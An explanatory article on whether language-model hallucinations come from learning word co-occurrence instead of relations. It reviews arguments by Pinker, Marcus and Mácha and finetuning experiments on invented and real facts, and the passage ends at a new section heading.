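# Do language models hallucinate because they fail to learn the relations in their training text?

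## What does the hypothesis claim?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing and use them to run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models write fluently on almost any subject, even when what they write is false. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes some early examples. In one, ChatGPT supported a medical claim by citing a nonexistent article, which it attributed to real authors and a real journal. In another, a court sanctioned lawyers who had cited six nonexistent cases. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations and disagree about what causes them.

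One proposed cause of hallucination is that a model learns which words tend to appear together in its training text, but not how the things they name are related. On this view, a model learns that "Marie Curie" and "Paris" appear in the same passages without learning what Curie did there, and then writes whatever fits the pattern. The fix would be to make the relations explicit, either in the training text or in a separate store of facts. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have each defended parts of this hypothesis, but no single author has defended all of it.

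### Word prediction and stored facts

During training, a model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The usual measure of error for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. Training lowers the average error over all the training text. To write, the trained model picks a token using the probabilities it has assigned, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

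That formula has no term for truth, so training adjusts the weights to fit a false sentence just as it does a true one. But a model still learns facts by learning to predict text, because a model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" can also answer a question about France's capital. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without a search or a supplied document. The hypothesis is mainly about the weights, though many chatbots now search the web before they answer and so mix parametric knowledge with retrieved text.

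To say what a model has failed to learn, we need a way to write down relations. The simplest is the fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A collection of fact triples forms a knowledge graph. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026) describes a knowledge graph as a labelled network in which the nodes stand for entities or concepts and the links stand for relations of a stated type. A familiar example is Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia. The labels matter here because without them, Curie would still be linked to both Paris and Warsaw, but the graph would not show which city was her birthplace.

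Triples leave out a good deal of what sentences can express. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not share one mother, and a triple such as (Swede, has, mother) does not record that difference. Lenat and Marcus therefore count knowledge graphs among the fast but less expressive forms of logic. Much of the research on factual knowledge in language models uses birthplaces and capitals, partly because they fit the triple format well.

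### Errors about the world and errors about a text

Here, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false, or unsupported by its training data or by the text it was given. A statement can be false without being unfaithful to the given text, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a biography that wrongly says Marie Curie was born in Kraków. A summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to the biography but false, while one that says she was born in Warsaw is true but unfaithful to the biography.

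*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers both by defining hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that shows up in the output. Under this definition, anyone measuring hallucination has to specify which world is the reference and how to handle conflicts between sources. In the Kraków case, the reference is either the historical record or the user's document, and switching from one to the other reverses the verdict on each summary. Boudourides, following research on automatic summaries, further divides errors about a supplied text into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not support.

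The hypothesis applies most directly to errors about the world, because a model makes these when it relies on knowledge stored in its parameters. When a model misreads a document in its prompt, the cause may be quite different.

### A toy corpus

In an invented example, 100 sentences mention Marie Curie. Ninety also mention Paris, and ten mention Warsaw. Sixty of the Paris sentences are about Curie's work in the city, and 30 are about her daughter Irène, who was born there. Only the ten Warsaw sentences give Curie's own birthplace.

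A learner of co-occurrence statistics records how often words appear near each other, regardless of what the text says about them. When asked "Where was Marie Curie born?", it wrongly answers Paris, with a probability of 0.9, because 90 of the 100 Curie sentences contain Paris. Counting more words together does not help so long as the count ignores who was born. If the learner also counts the word "born", it uses only the 40 sentences that contain "Marie Curie", "born" and a city. Thirty of these contain Paris, because they mention the birth of her daughter Irène, and ten contain Warsaw, so the learner still answers Paris, with a probability of 0.75.

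A learner of relations turns the same sentences into three fact triples: (Marie Curie, worked in, Paris), (Irène, born in, Paris) and (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). It answers the question by looking for a triple with Marie Curie as subject and "born in" as relation, and it finds Warsaw. It would give the same answer whether the text mentioned her birth in Warsaw once or ten times.

| Question | Learner of co-occurrence | Learner of relations |
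|---|---|---|
| Where was Marie Curie born? | Paris | Warsaw |
| Where did Marie Curie work? | Paris | Paris |
| Was Marie Curie born in Paris? | Yes | No, if it also has the rule that a person has one birthplace |
| Where did Marie Curie marry? | Paris | No triple, so no answer |

The second row is a warning to anyone who tests real models: both learners get it right, so a correct answer does not reveal which kind of learner produced it. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes so far as to classify true answers that a model reaches by faulty reasoning as "procedural hallucinations". The definition used here does not stretch that far when the training data support the answer. In the last row the relation learner has an empty place where the fact should be, and an empty place is something that a system can detect. The co-occurrence learner has no such gap. It always has a most frequent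 city. (The Curies married in Sceaux, just outside Paris.)

Real language models differ from both of these learners. They predict each word from all the preceding words in order, and in the toy corpus only one city follows the exact words "Marie Curie was born in". To reach the lowest possible prediction error on those sentences, a model has to predict Warsaw there. Training therefore rewards a model for keeping relations apart, at least where the preceding words distinguish them. What happens when the wording changes is an open question. If the corpus never contains "Curie's birthplace is", the model has to generalise, and it may rely on the ten sentences that state the relation or on the 90 that merely contain a familiar city.

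The idea that word statistics can carry meaning is much older than language models. University of Virginia's *What Large Language Models Know* traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris, who in 1954 gave scientific form to the distributional hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that one can infer what a word means from the words that appear around it, without examining what it refers to. The success of language models is some evidence for Harris's view, and the hypothesis about hallucination is in effect a claim about the limits of that success.

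### Three claims and what would refute them

Three separate claims are bundled together here, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The **learning claim** is that models learn co-occurrence statistics instead of relations. Evidence against it would be a model that has learned a factual association, meaning a fact it can use in new ways, such as reversing it, negating it or reasoning from it. For example, a model's training text might state Marie Curie's birthplace only once, in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", but mention her with Paris in 90 other sentences. If the model could then name a physicist born in Warsaw and reject Paris as Curie's birthplace, it would be hard to argue that it had learned only which words appear together. Several groups have run experiments like this, in which word patterns and facts point to different answers.

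The answer may well be a matter of degree. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Ben Levinstein holds that models form partial hypotheses about how pieces of the world work and also use shallower statistical shortcuts. The same article describes a model that Keyon Vafa and coworkers trained on New York taxi journeys. It gave usable routes through Manhattan, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and connections that do not exist, and when they added closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. The model had learned something about how streets connect, but some of it was wrong, so it does not fit a simple choice between "relations" and "co-occurrence". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the broader dispute,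 between those who credit models with human-like capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching, to old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

The **causal claim** is that models hallucinate because they fail to learn relations. This needs separate evidence, because a model could learn relations poorly and still hallucinate mostly for other reasons. If the claim is right, wrong answers should tend to be words that often appear with the subject in the training text. A model that gets Curie's birthplace wrong should often say Paris and hardly ever Lisbon. Errors scattered over all cities would be evidence against the claim. So would hallucinations about facts that a model demonstrably has in usable form but fails to produce when asked in an unexpected way, because the claim requires a failure of encoding (getting a fact in), not recall (getting a stored fact out).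 The claim also has difficulty with facts that appear nowhere in the training text, since there was no relation to learn. Fields Institute's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarises a rival explanation, that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If hallucinations fell sharply once developers rewarded declining to answer, while the relations the model had learned stayed the same, that would suggest that these incentives cause much of the hallucination.

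The **remedy claim** is that making relations explicit would reduce hallucinations. The cleanest test is to write the same facts in two versions, one in ordinary prose and one with every relation spelled out, then train two otherwise identical models on them and compare their errors. Equal error rates would refute the claim for that setting. Both versions must state each fact equally often, because rewritten text usually repeats facts more, and the extra exposure alone may reduce errors. A successful remedy would not prove the other two claims, because a database can also correct a model that never saw the fact, or one that learned the relation but failed to recall it.

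### Pinker and Marcus

The psychologist Steven Pinker made both the learning claim and the causal claim in a June 2025 conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) quotes his remarks. Pinker said that neural networks generalise by similarity to their training data, and that they blend things of kinds that tend to go together, even when those particular things never did. He called the results "hallucinations or confabulations or blends". He thought they had a systematic cause, which is that there is "nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as the proposition that the capital of France is Paris.

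Pinker was more guarded three months later, in a September interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*. He said that the models could do more than he would have guessed from their design, and that his intuitions might be useless at such scales. He also noted that their many layers capture abstract patterns that no individual word triggers. He called hallucinations "a hint" that models work differently from human brains. This claim is weaker than saying that models contain no propositions, and it allows that a model might represent some relations by unfamiliar means.

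Pinker credits the point about hallucinations to his former student Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks on these grounds since 2001. Marcus stated the learning claim most clearly in December 2022, in *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, when the models in question were GPT-3 and its relatives. Human text connects subjects to predicates, such as England to a number of Eurovision wins. Marcus wrote that during training GPT "sometimes loses track of the precise relations" between entities and their properties, which psychologists call bindings. He attributed the loss to embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Words with similar uses get similar lists, which helps a model substitute synonyms and related phrases but can also lead it to give one thing the properties of another. His example was a chatbot that recommended churros,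 the fried pastries, as surgical tools because their compact size allows precision. Some small objects do allow precision in surgery, and the chatbot wrongly applied that property to churros. By writing "sometimes", Marcus claimed that GPT learns these relations unreliably, rather than that it fails to learn them at all.

By May 2025, Marcus had given a fuller account of the causal claim in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* His example is a biography in which Google's AI Overviews described the actor Harry Shearer as British, though he was born and raised in Los Angeles. Marcus compares the output to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks of a story: a person is a [nationality] [profession] known for [something]. Shearer and the film *This Is Spinal Tap* appear together so often that the last blank is filled correctly. But words for actors, comedians and musicians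 also often appear with "British", which leads to the wrong nationality. In the toy corpus, the misleading city often appeared with Curie herself. The mechanism here is a step more general, because the misleading word often appears with the category Shearer belongs to.

This explanation is plausible, but Marcus came up with it after seeing a single error. He did not look inside the model or compare actors who often work with British colleagues to actors who rarely do. The example is also not a clean test of what the model learned in training, because AI Overviews uses search results to write its summaries. It does rule out missing information as the cause, since Shearer's Wikipedia page gives the right answer near the top. The model therefore either never learned the relation or failed to use it.

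Marcus has taken two positions on the remedy that are hard to reconcile. In his account, a model produces true and false statements by the same process of reconstructing likely words, and he concludes in *Humans versus Machines* that some errors would remain "even with perfect data". He expects better results from a differently built AI in which facts are "first-class citizens". This suggests that rewriting the training text would not cure hallucinations, or at least not completely. Yet in 2023 he and Doug Lenat proposed something close to such a rewrite. Lenat had spent decades on Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge written in formal logic, with programs that draw conclusions from it. They suggested that Cyc could generate millions or billions of statements that are true by default, and that developers could train future language models on these statements to bias the models towards correctness.

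Their reason, unlike Pinker's, was that much of what everybody knows never gets written down. They reported that a web search on whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages on related questions but no answer to that one, because nobody needs to be told. A model would lack such a relation however well it learned from text, since the text does not contain it. The proposal can therefore be a good one even if the learning claim is false.

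### Propositions as basis vectors

In a March 2026 article in *Philosophies*, Mácha tries to turn Pinker's remark into a rigorous argument. Mácha first separates two problems. The *truth source problem* is that nothing reliably marks the true statements in a model's input, since training text contains errors, users make mistakes, and search results can mislead. The *truth representation problem* is that a model, in Mácha's view, has no internal format for a statement that can be true or false. Either problem could exist without the other, because a model trained only on true statements might still be unable to represent them as true, and a model with a perfect format for truths would be no use if nobody supplied any.

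Mácha argues that hallucination is a failure to produce true output, and that a system must be able to represent truth internally to produce only true output. Truth belongs to whole propositions, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and not to single words such as "Warsaw", so a system that represents truth must represent propositions. Language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no dedicated place for a proposition and its truth value. Truth therefore cannot constrain what they generate, and they recombine familiar words into claims that occur nowhere in their training text. Mácha calls this error confabulation and holds that cleaner data would not remove it. Mácha considers solving the representation problem necessary but not sufficient for avoiding hallucinations.

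Mácha counts something as a proposition only if it is a discrete unit that can combine with others, has a definite truth value or probability, can be found and changed without affecting the rest, and is linked to some checkable state of affairs. A triple in an outside knowledge graph does not qualify, because it is not part of the model's own representation. For the same reason, Mácha thinks attaching a search engine does not address the real problem. This view conflicts with one popular version of the remedy claim, which proposes moving facts into a database.

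The main empirical support comes from attempts to edit facts in trained models. Mácha cites work from 2021 in which researchers corrected a model's answer for the capital of Namibia to Windhoek and also made "Moscow" less likely as its answer for the capital of Russia. If the two facts were stored separately, changing one should not affect the other. The result is good evidence that facts in such models overlap, but much weaker evidence that the overlap causes ordinary hallucinations, which occur in models that nobody has edited.

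The second step of the argument is also open to doubt. A pocket calculator gives correct sums without any representation of truth, because its workings track arithmetic. Perhaps a language model could likewise be reliable about capital cities because its workings track which cities are capitals. The philosopher David Chalmers holds roughly this position. He argues that a model's middle layers can store factual associations, and that predicting words as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world. Mácha replies that predicting the most probable word is a different goal from predicting the true one, and that Chalmers plays down how often models hallucinate. Researchers can measure how often models hallucinate, and the rate varies by model and by question, so this part of the dispute is partly empirical.

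Mácha's own proposal concerns the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent everything. A space of such vectors has a basis, a minimal set of directions from which one can build every other vector by adding and scaling. In present models these directions have no particular meaning, and each fact is spread over many of them. Mácha would give each atomic proposition its own direction, at right angles to the rest, so that changing one could not affect another. Mácha uses "atomic" as Ludwig Wittgenstein did in the *Tractatus*, to mean that the truth of one such proposition implies nothing about the truth of any other.

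That requirement is hard to meet, as Wittgenstein later found. (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) cannot both be true, so they are not independent, and the same goes for every relation that allows only one object. If the two were stored as directions at right angles, a model could accept both. Mácha treats independence as an engineering ideal and proposes handling such conflicts at a higher level of the system, which would then have to solve part of the problem. A space with *d* dimensions can also hold at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, and *d* in a large language model is typically in the thousands or low tens of thousands, far fewer than the facts in even a modest encyclopedia. Mácha acknowledges that the vectors needed would far outnumber the roughly 50,000 tokens he gives as a model's vocabulary.

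Nobody has built such a system. Mácha describes it as a speculative research programme and reports that, as of late 2025, no language model in commercial use stored atomic facts in this way. The closest existing tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into millions of separate features, many of which respond mainly to one recognisable concept or statement. It describes a model after training and does not change how the model stores anything. Mácha concedes that current models represent atomic propositions, though spread across a vast number of vectors, and so disagrees with Pinker's "nothing in there". Mácha objects that the facts are tangled together, but a model with tangled facts may still have learned many relations.

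## Do models learn facts or word patterns?

The most direct test of whether models learn the relations in their training text is Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They finetuned existing models (trained them further on a small amount of new text) to teach them a few invented facts, then checked what the models could do with those facts. They concluded that models finetuned on plain statements of fact learn mostly which words go together. Models finetuned on passages that conveyed the same facts only indirectly did much better.

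### Invented countries, cities and animals

The researchers invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and gave each capital an animal it is famous for. For example, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. Since the names are made up, a model can know these facts only from the experiment.

The researchers put the 40 facts into two kinds of text. The plain text states each fact in about ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". The indirect text never states that Copperton is the capital. One template gives colours to four cities: Northbridge is red, Salton is blue, Copperton is green and Greystone is yellow. It ends by stating that Andoria's capital is green, so a reader can work out that the capital is Copperton. The colours and the other three cities change at random between passages, so Copperton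 is not consistently paired with green. Two other templates turn the fact into a multiple-choice question with a lettered answer.

In training, a model has to learn different things to predict each text well. To finish the plain sentence, it only has to produce "Copperton" when "capital" and "Andoria" have just appeared. Once it does so reliably, its error is near the minimum and it has almost nothing left to learn. In the colour passage, the word to predict is "green". A model that does not know the capital can only guess among four colours, for an average error of −log 0.25, or about 1.4. To do better, it has to recall the capital without writing it down and then find that city's colour in the passage.

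Zhang and colleagues describe the indirect text as having no statistical co-occurrence, because four cities appear alongside Andoria in a passage and none stands out. That is true within a single passage, but Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while each of the other cities, which are drawn at random, appears in about one in six. A learner that counted co-occurrences over all the passages would therefore still pick Copperton. The more important difference is probably that the indirect text requires a model to use the fact to predict the next word.

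### The comparison ratio and the negation ratio

Zhang and colleagues computed two ratios for each fact to see what the models had learned. In the formulas below, *s* is the subject (Andoria), *r* is the relation (capital city), *o* is the correct object (Copperton) and *o′* is another object of the same kind (such as Northbridge).

Comparison ratio = *p*(*o* | *s*, *r*) / *p*(*o′* | *s*, *r*)

Negation ratio = *p*(*o* | *s*, *r*) / *p*(*o* | *s*, not *r*)

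Both ratios have the same numerator, the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is". The comparison ratio divides it by the probability of "Northbridge" after the same words. The negation ratio divides it by the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.90 after "is" and "Northbridge" 0.001. The comparison ratio is 900, strongly in favor of the right city. But if the model also gives "Copperton" 0.88 after "is not", the negation ratio is 0.90/0.88, or about 1.02. The word "not" makes almost no difference, so 88 times in 100 the model will write that the capital of Andoria is not Copperton. A second model gives "Copperton" 0.60 after "is", "Northbridge" 0.02, and "Copperton" only 0.03 after "is not". Its comparison ratio is 30 and its negation ratio is 20.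 It handles the negation much better than the first model, even though it gives the right city a lower probability after "is".

The real results were similar. The researchers tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 7B. They reported each ratio as a logarithm, so 0 means that the two probabilities are equal. After training on plain text, the comparison ratio was between 13.6 and 22.1, and the negation ratio was 0.003 or less. After training on indirect text, the comparison ratio fell to between 2.1 and 6.5, and the negation ratio rose to between 1.6 and 3.4. If the logarithms are natural, those higher negation ratios mean that "not" made the right city 5 to 30 times less likely.

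We would expect a negation ratio near 1 if a model learns co-occurrence, but the ratio could have another cause. The plain text trains a model to write "Copperton" straight after "The capital city of Andoria is", and heavy training on a few hundred similar sentences may override its normal handling of "not". In the indirect text, a city name never directly follows those words. Zhang and colleagues computed the ratios only for invented facts, so the ratios don't show whether the same models ignore "not" in a sentence about France and Paris.

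### Questions that need more than recall

The researchers then asked five kinds of question, each preceded by five solved examples. For a simple question, they asked, for example, which animal Copperton is famous for. A multiple-choice question offered four animals. For a reverse question, they asked which city is famous for its lion. To test indirect reasoning, which also requires common knowledge, they asked whether the famous animal of Copperton (a lion) or that of Northbridge (a turtle) runs faster. To test two-step reasoning, which joins two facts, they asked which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

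| Model | Finetuned on | Simple | Multiple choice | Reverse | Indirect reasoning | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain text | 100 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Indirect text | 100 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain text | 100 | 42.5 | 36.2 | 61.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Indirect text | 97.5 | 100 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Plain text | 100 | 53.1 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
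| Gemma 7B | Indirect text | 95.0 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 81.2 |

Models finetuned on plain text answered every simple question correctly and did badly on the rest. The question comparing two animals has only two possible answers, so Gemma's 55% is close to guessing. The larger Llama did no better than the smaller one, but the researchers finetuned it with a different method, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Scores on the reverse questions are low even though several of the plain wordings put the city or animal first, so the reversal curse cannot be the whole explanation. The reversal curse is a model's tendency to fail when a question reverses the order it was trained on.

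The multiple-choice column deserves the least weight. Two of the three indirect templates are multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues note that training on that format makes the test meaningless. They also used multiple-choice scores to choose the training settings for each text. The gains on reverse and two-step questions are better evidence and too large to dismiss.

Unlike the toy corpus, with its Warsaw and Paris example, none of the five tests sets a relation against a misleading word pattern. In the invented world, each country has one city and each city has one animal, so a model that had learned only which names go together could in principle answer every question in the table. It could go from Andoria to its only city, and from that city to its only animal. The low scores show that models trained on the plain text could not use what they had stored in new ways, so they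 had not learned factual associations in the full sense. The scores do not show that the models stored counts of neighbouring words, and only the negation ratio bears on that question.

The experiment also provides little evidence for the causal claim. That claim predicts which wrong animal a model will name when it hallucinates, but Zhang and colleagues report only how often the models were right. Every question also had an answer that the model had been trained on, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where a model makes up an answer about a subject it has learned nothing about.

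### Removing what each layer learned

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. To find the layers that held the new knowledge, Zhang and colleagues returned one layer after another to its weights from before finetuning and watched for the point at which accuracy fell. They did this from the first layer upwards and from the last layer downwards.

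The model's answers to simple questions depended on changes in its middle layers when it had learned from plain text, and on changes in the lowest third of its layers when it had learned from indirect text. Its accuracy on multiple-choice and reasoning questions depended on the lowest third in both cases. The researchers concluded that models store co-occurrence statistics in the middle layers and factual associations in the lower ones.

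Each kind of knowledge tends to be stored in particular layers, but its location is not fixed. When the researchers allowed only the lowest third of the layers to change during finetuning on plain text, the models did not reason noticeably better. The researchers attribute this to co-occurrence statistics being learned in the lower layers when no others are available.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found the same kind of failure with real facts and explained it differently. They finetuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, choosing facts the models mostly did not know. The models then recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that combined two of them, such as which drug targets a gene expressed in embryos. The models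 scored at least 77% on easier questions, which asked what two entities had in common.

Dai and colleagues then copied a model's internal representation of the entity named in the question from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose to 2.2 to 6.2 times its previous level. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 18% to 46%. The copying added no new information, so the model already had what it needed. It helped when representations from early or late layers were copied into the middle layers. On this account, the middle layers carry out multi-step reasoning, but finetuning stores facts in places where they don't reach those layers.

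Both groups find usable information in the early layers, but they disagree about what the middle layers do. They also used different methods. Zhang and colleagues removed changes to weights, while Dai and colleagues moved representations. If Dai and colleagues are right, many of these errors are failures of recall in a broad sense, because the model stores the fact but cannot access it in the computation that requires it. Their result does not settle whether the stored information includes the relation, because a link from "embryo" to the right gene might be enough to answer the chained question even if it doesn't specify how the two are related.

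### Indirect text and weight resetting on real facts

Zhang and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first is to train on indirect text. The second, which they call active forgetting, works with ordinary statements and has three steps:

1. Finetune the model on the plain text until its error stops falling.
2. Return the weights in the upper two-thirds of the layers to their values before finetuning, and keep the changes in the lowest third.
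3. Finetune the whole model on the same text again.

The reasoning behind resetting the upper layers is that word patterns are quick to learn and are enough to predict plain sentences. Once a model has learned them, its error is as low as it can go, so further training doesn't lead it to learn anything better. Resetting the upper layers removes much of what the model relied on, so its error jumps and the lower layers keep learning. On the invented facts, this raised two-step accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2% for the smaller Llama and from 35.0% to 46.2% for the larger. Both models still scored far below the 91% or more they reached with indirect text.

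They then tried the fixes on real facts in two tests. The first, MQuAKE-T, uses facts that had recently been added to Wikipedia. The second uses 1,000 Wikipedia articles, with questions that combine several facts. The models had to answer without seeing the articles.

| Model | Training | MQuAKE-T, one step | MQuAKE-T, several steps | Wikipedia articles, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 81.3 | 27.4 | – |
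| Llama 3 8B | Plain text | 98.5 | 61.3 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain text with reset | 98.8 | 66.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Indirect text | 97.8 | 74.6 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 87.0 | 49.7 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain text | 98.8 | 77.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain text with reset | 98.7 | 80.1 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Indirect text | 98.0 | 85.7 | – |

Both fixes still help, but by much less. Indirect text adds 13 and 8 percentage points to the Llama models' two-step accuracy, compared with more than 50 on invented facts. Resetting adds between 1 and 5 points. This may be partly because the models already knew most of these facts. Before any finetuning, they answered more than 80% of the one-step questions correctly, so they had less to learn from plain text. With the Wikipedia articles, which are closer to ordinary training text, resetting adds only one or two points.

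Dai and colleagues tested a third fix, based on their own account of the layers. During finetuning they added a penalty that pulls the middle layer's representation of an entity towards a later layer's. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, without harming recall of the facts. This fix copies information into the middle layers, which is nearly the opposite of the weight reset, which wipes them. Both work to some extent, so their success is weak evidence for either theory of where facts are stored.

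### When explicit statements teach less

These results count against the remedy claim. "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" is about as close to a fact triple as an English sentence can get. The plain text stated that triple in many wordings, and the models learned to recite it. But all three models reasoned better after training on indirect passages, in which a reader has to infer the relation. So, at least in finetuning, stating a relation explicitly is not enough to make a model learn it in a usable form.

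Zhang and colleagues chose the number of passes through the text separately for each version and did not hold exposure to the facts equal, so this was not the clean comparison that the remedy claim needs. Their result also does not imply that training text should be obscure. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, got good results by making text more explicit in a different way. They built a small world of 110 categories based on real ones and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They then finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on short articles about this world. A typical test was whether the model could conclude that gruds are rony from the separate statements that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. The wrong options used words that were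 true of other things in the same world, so the model could not pass by spotting familiar words.

Plain finetuning did worse than putting the articles in the prompt, which suggests that the model could reason about the nonsense world but had stored it poorly. The researchers then had a model rephrase and reverse the training sentences and write conclusions that followed from combining articles. Adding this material to the training text improved results throughout, and often worked better than putting the articles in the prompt. Questions about a category remained hard when the text gave only its parent category.

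The added material states what follows from the relations, while the plain text of Zhang and colleagues only repeated them. A colour passage is similar to the added material, because a model has to work out a consequence of the fact to predict the last word. This suggests a more promising version of the remedy claim, that training text should show facts in use. Whether this holds for rewriting whole training collections is a separate question.

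### Can a word pattern become a fact?

Zhang and colleagues treat co-occurrence and factual association as two forms of knowledge, with the first interfering with the second. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that rote learning can also be a first step towards factual association. They had models memorise invented pairs joined by a meaningless symbol, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". At this stage, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. The researchers then finetuned it briefly on half of the pairs, using a single meaningful wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". Accuracy rose to 76%, and the model also improved on pairs left out of the second stage and on questions in other languages.

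The second stage did not work when the models memorised pairs without the meaningless symbol. The same symbol marked every mother pair, and each other relation had a different one, so the symbol acted as a relation label whose meaning the model learned later. The experiment therefore shows a model storing labelled links, not just which words occur together. More demanding uses of the memorised facts improved less. After further training on some reversed facts, accuracy on the other reversed questions rose from 0 to 26%. On questions that combine two facts, accuracy rose from 14% to 36% with deeper memorisation, compared with 95% when both facts were in the prompt.

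Another possible objection is that Zhang and colleagues did not let models write out their reasoning before answering (called thinking), as most leading models now do. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, prompting one Qwen model to think raised its accuracy on chained questions from 12% to 39%. This is a large gain, but the model still failed most of the questions even though it could recall almost every fact they required.

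### From finetuning to pretraining

All the experiments so far gave new facts to a finished model. Most of the facts a chatbot can state come from pretraining, the first and much longer stage of training on a vast collection of text. A common fact may appear there thousands of times, in arguments and jokes as well as plain statements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why models learn facts successfully in pretraining, and they list testing only finetuning as one limitation of their work.

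Some evidence suggests that models trained from scratch rely less on co-occurrence as training continues. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trains models on speech addressed to children, paired with descriptions of the surroundings, and measures how much a word in the description helps a model predict the matching word in speech. Early in training, the benefit tracked how often the two words had appeared together. Later improvements did not, so the models must have been using something other than co-occurrence. However, the experiment tested links between words and things in a scene, not facts such as the capitals of countries.

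Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) challenge the learning claim more directly in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained models from scratch on a star-shaped network, in which many long chains of points lead out from one centre. The models memorised pairs of neighbouring points and were trained on some complete routes from the centre to the end of a chain. They could then produce routes to other endpoints, although those routes had never appeared as a whole in training. The first step is the hard one, because the model has to connect the endpoint to a point many links away to pick the right chain.

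A table of co-occurring pairs would make that very difficult. In such a table, each point has an arbitrary vector, and a separate matrix records which points were neighbours. In the trained models, points close together in the network had come to have similar vectors, even if they had never appeared together. The models had learned the network's overall structure from local pairs alone, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory. The evidence comes only from symbolic puzzles, and on large networks the models needed to see each pair in both orders. The researchers also warn that such a memory is approximate and may produce associations that do not exist. If so, some hallucinations could come from learning too much structure rather than too little.

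The best evidence on relations that models learned in pretraining is from October 2026, when Mehri and Schütze tested 11 models on 70 relations in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. For a relation such as the continent of a place, they secretly replaced each continent with an animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They finetuned a model on some of the places, presenting the animals as emblems in a novel, and then asked for the emblems of places they had left out. A model that has learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab can get Munich right only by using what it already knows about the two cities.

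Models did this well for some relations and badly for others. Success was easier to predict from whether a simple linear classifier could read the answer from the model's internal representation of the subject before finetuning than from how accurately the model could state the original facts. Across relations, the classifier measure correlated with success at between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model, and at 0.70 or more after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support new learning active, and facts that a model can only recall inert. The gap between reciting a fact and using it is therefore not limited to invented countries, but its size depends heavily on the relation.

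## Do familiar associations cause false answers?

Zhang and colleagues did not report which wrong answers their models gave, so their experiment could not test whether familiar associations cause false answers. To check whether wrong answers tend to be words that often appear with the subject, researchers need either a model whose training text they can search or questions whose familiar answer is wrong.

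### Counting names in the training text

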